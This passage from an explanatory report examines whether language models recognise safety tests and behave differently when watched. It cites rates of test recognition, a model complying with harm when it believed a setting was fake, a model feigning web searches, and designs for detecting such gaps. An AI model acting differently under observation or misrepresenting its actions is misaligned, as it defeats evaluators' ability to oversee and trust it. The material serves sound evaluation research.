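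OpenAI's own tests are even easier to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) applied three measures to GPT-5.2 and also included simulated use, in which the model writes a new reply to a real conversation.

| What GPT-5.2 was responding to | It labels the transcript a test when asked | Its reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | It reasons about how it is overseen or graded |
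|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

Models recognized tests mostly from obvious features of format, such as a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the question otherwise, so the first column is closer to an upper limit. The second column can be too low, because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says the model's internal activity showed signs that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts. Most of the turns with these signs contained no mention of the suspicion.

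It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic suppressed the signs of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that in some cases the model became more likely to misbehave when tempted. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research could not rule out that the same model's low rate of deception was partly due to its recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator later declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being evaluated so often.

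By contrast, Knecht and colleagues added and removed such remarks in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers. The findings are compatible if the written remark is only a symptom. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

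Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that readings of the model's internal activity suggested it sometimes believed the setting was fake and meant to test whether it would refuse, then complied anyway. A failure in a staged test therefore needs interpretation, as a pass does. However, a model that causes harm whenever it believes a setting is fake is dangerous if it mistakes a real setting for a fake one.

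### Ordinary use or staged tests

Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find a way to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied in the same article that sampling random interactions does not reveal new problems before they happen.

Sampling is also a slow way to study rare requests. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a dangerous request, an assessor would need to sample 30 million conversations to find 3,000 such requests. Staged tests can supply all 3,000 before release, including kinds of attack that no customer has tried yet.

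The simulation by Williams and colleagues is a partial compromise. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove names and other identifying details, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. They use the rate of faults in these replies to forecast the rate after release. For faults whose frequency changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the same categories. But across all 20 kinds of fault in GPT-5.4, the forecasts did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

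Williams and colleagues report a result that bears directly on Steinhardt's objection. GPT-5.1 had a new habit of using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught this before release. For GPT-5.4, however, they forecast 1.7 cases of the same fault per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real product, and they expect engineers to be able to reduce those differences.

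Anyone with access to a model can try the method without the company's private data, but only the developer can check the resulting forecasts against actual use. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its forecasts for OpenAI's models were typically within a factor of about three, but the errors were about 37 times larger for faults connected with agents' work. Even a threefold error is large when the claimed rate is 1 in 1,000, because the true rate could be about 1 in 330.

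Better wording would also improve staged tests. The UK AI Security Institute asked 23 models human-written questions about whether they were AI. The phrasing explained 26% to 37% of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model explained 10% to 18%. If an assessor writes all the requests in one style, the results may therefore reflect that style more than the model.

### Private conversations and model internals

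Outsiders can also study real conversations through a tool that returns only totals, as three research groups did with data from Anthropic. The conversations had already happened, so the study could not influence them, but the researchers could not check how Claude had classified them.

METR tested one such judgement by having Claude estimate how long tasks would take without AI. The estimates were correlated with known times from an earlier study of developers. To check other categories, outsiders could send the product several hundred conversations of their own and see whether the totals changed as expected. An AI system from another company could also reclassify a sample inside the developer's systems. Outsiders would learn more about the tool's accuracy from either check than from Imperial College London's audit of the programme, which concerned privacy.

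Examining a model's internal activity could show that it recognizes a test even when it never says so. Anthropic uses a program that translates this activity into sentences. In one simulated conversation, Mythos 5.1 behaved well while giving a dependent user emotional support over several months. Nobody had mentioned grading, yet the program's output described the exchange as a "reward-model scoring example". The translations came from an early version of the model. A Claude-based investigator searched for the revealing passages, so the investigator's mistakes may resemble those of the model it was studying.

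Outside assessors need a model's weights to repeat this work, and developers of closed models rarely provide them. Assessors who have the weights can try the method on a model whose behaviour is already known. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it detected a test, then altered its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This shows that the method can uncover behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model, but behaviour that arose by accident may be harder to find.

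### When a result expires

A model can pass a realistic test in March and behave differently in April because the system around it has changed. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with a memory changes from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared an update. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many faults varied more while a single GPT model was in service than between that model and the next. Some of this variation probably came from changes in OpenAI's instructions to the model.

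Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but filters on Fable 5.1 can switch a conversation to an older model. Anthropic found that this switching made behaviour slightly worse on several measures. A cryptographic proof that the product used the tested weights would therefore not be enough to show that the test result still applied.

Richard and colleagues recommend defining when results expire and naming an owner for the remaining uncertainty. Results could expire after any change to the weights, instructions, tools, filters or fallback model, and on a set date for systems that accumulate memory. Small regular checks can catch large changes between full tests. If the rate of helping with dangerous requests had risen to 1%, a weekly run of 300 such requests would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. At 0.2%, the run would produce no failures more than half the time.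 The checks also need new and realistic requests, because a model that recognises the weekly test may keep passing it while its ordinary behaviour gets worse.

### What would settle the question

To measure how differently a model behaves when it is being tested, researchers could send it similar dangerous requests in two forms. They would present some as an ordinary safety test and send the rest from ordinary accounts, in conversations modelled on real ones. The developer would have to permit this without learning which accounts were involved. Beforehand, the researchers would ask the model in separate sessions to tell the disguised conversations from real ones. If it did better than chance, they would need to make the disguised conversations more realistic.

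Graders who did not know which form of a request had produced each answer would then count the failures. The researchers would need about 23,500 requests in each form to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.2%. With access to the model's weights, they could also suppress its internal signs of recognizing a test and check whether the failure rate in the staged test rose to match the rate in the other form.

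Developers could publish forecasts of how often common faults will occur before each release and let an outsider score them against actual use. OpenAI finalized its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but it had updated the method after the release, and it scored the forecasts itself.

Assessors could use such data from several releases to decide how many tests to require. If failures were consistently three times as common in use as in tests, an assessor could ask for 9,000 tests without a failure instead of 3,000. But if the ratio varied unpredictably from one model to the next, no number of staged tests would be enough to support the developer's claim.
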